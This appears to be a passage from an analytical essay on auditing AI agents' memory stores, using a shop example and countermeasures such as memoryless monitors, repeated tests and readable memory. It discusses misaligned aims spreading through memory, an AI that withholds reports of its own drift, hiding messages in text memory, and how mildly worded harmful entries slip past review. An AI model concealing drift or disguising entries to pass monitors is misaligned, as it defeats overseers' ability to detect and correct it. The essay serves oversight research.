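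Deleted entries are useful as evidence if agents can't read them. Wang and colleagues set some derived memories aside for auditing and block the agent from retrieving them. An owner could mix harmful entries from last year with harmful ones from this month, hide the dates, and ask a reviewer who has never seen the store to flag the bad ones. If the reviewer catches fewer of the recent entries, harmful wording has become less conspicuous. A fair comparison requires identifying the harmful entries in both groups by their effects, and including the ones reviewers kept last year as well as the ones they deleted. Entries that users deleted for privacy don't belong in this archive.

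### Mallen's countermeasures and readable memory

Mallen's essay for Redwood Research proposes countermeasures for an AI whose aims go wrong after release. Because the AI started out mostly well behaved, its developer could ask the original version to write artificial memories containing misaligned ideas, then test which ones spread. The developer could also periodically ask the deployed AI whether its memory shows signs of such spread. An AI that has come to agree with an idea may not report it, so Mallen also suggests counting how often the AI refers to each item in memory. Those counts might show that the AI refers unusually often to the line about interruptions, despite its unremarkable wording.

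Another proposal is a monitor that runs on the same model but can't read the agent's memory. In the shop, it would see the agent import forty odd prices without asking, without having read the year of notes that make this seem normal. But it might lack the background to recognize a bad action, and it would cost more to run. Mallen would also repeat the full alignment tests while the agent is in use, although the people who run them are often busy with the next model. He thinks that help from the AI, repeated tests and a memoryless monitor could remove much of the risk without reducing performance much. The essay argues for these measures but doesn't test them.

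Mallen also favors resets, separate memories and memory in readable text. Text is easier to audit than memory stored as numbers, but it may be less useful to an AI, and an AI may find it easy to hide messages in it. The shops have a strong reason to use text, because an owner needs readable entries to compare versions, trace sources or test one entry by itself. Lin and colleagues describe a system that stores memories by updating a grid of numbers, where correcting one fact requires evidence of which updates produced it. They also cite a system that saves a model's internal state, where the model could reach a different decision from the saved state than from rereading the same visible text. A readable memory therefore doesn't always show everything that affects the agent.

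### Whether review defeats itself

In the worked examples, deleting suspicious entries leaves fewer harmful entries than deleting nothing, even if it favors disguise. One review by appearance removes 58 of the 100 harmful entries. If agents keep adding ten conspicuous and ten innocuous-looking harmful entries per round, the total just after each review levels off at about 91, whereas without review it grows without limit. In the copying example, innocuous-looking harmful entries increase even with review, but by 8% per round instead of 20%.

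The danger comes from what people do after a reassuring review. A second review of the 1,000 entries would flag only about half as many as the first. That could make it seem that the store has half the problems it had before, even though nearly all the innocuous-looking harmful entries would still be there.

Suppose the shop has a separate program that stops 80% of the harm before it reaches the tills, and that each harmful entry would otherwise do one unit of harm. With the program running, an unreviewed memory store does 20 units of harm and one reviewed once does about 8. If the owner switches the program off because the review came back clean, the harm rises to 42 units, more than twice the 20 units with the program and no review. On these figures, review increases harm whenever it leads the owner to drop a safeguard that stops more than 58% of the harm.

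People are most likely to make this kind of mistake when they treat the absence of warnings as proof of safety. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. Mallen's follow-up for Redwood Research criticizes AI companies for relying on pre-release tests even though an AI's aims can change after release. Anthropic's report on Mythos was the only company report it examined that discussed misalignment spreading during use.

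An owner can test how reliable a clean review is by adding twenty harmful entries to a copy of the memory store, ten worded bluntly and ten mildly, and asking the usual reviewer to check it. If the reviewer finds all the blunt entries but only one of the mild ones, a clean review is no reason to give the agent more freedom. The number of wrong prices that reach the tills is a better guide, because the agent can't lower it by rewording its notes.
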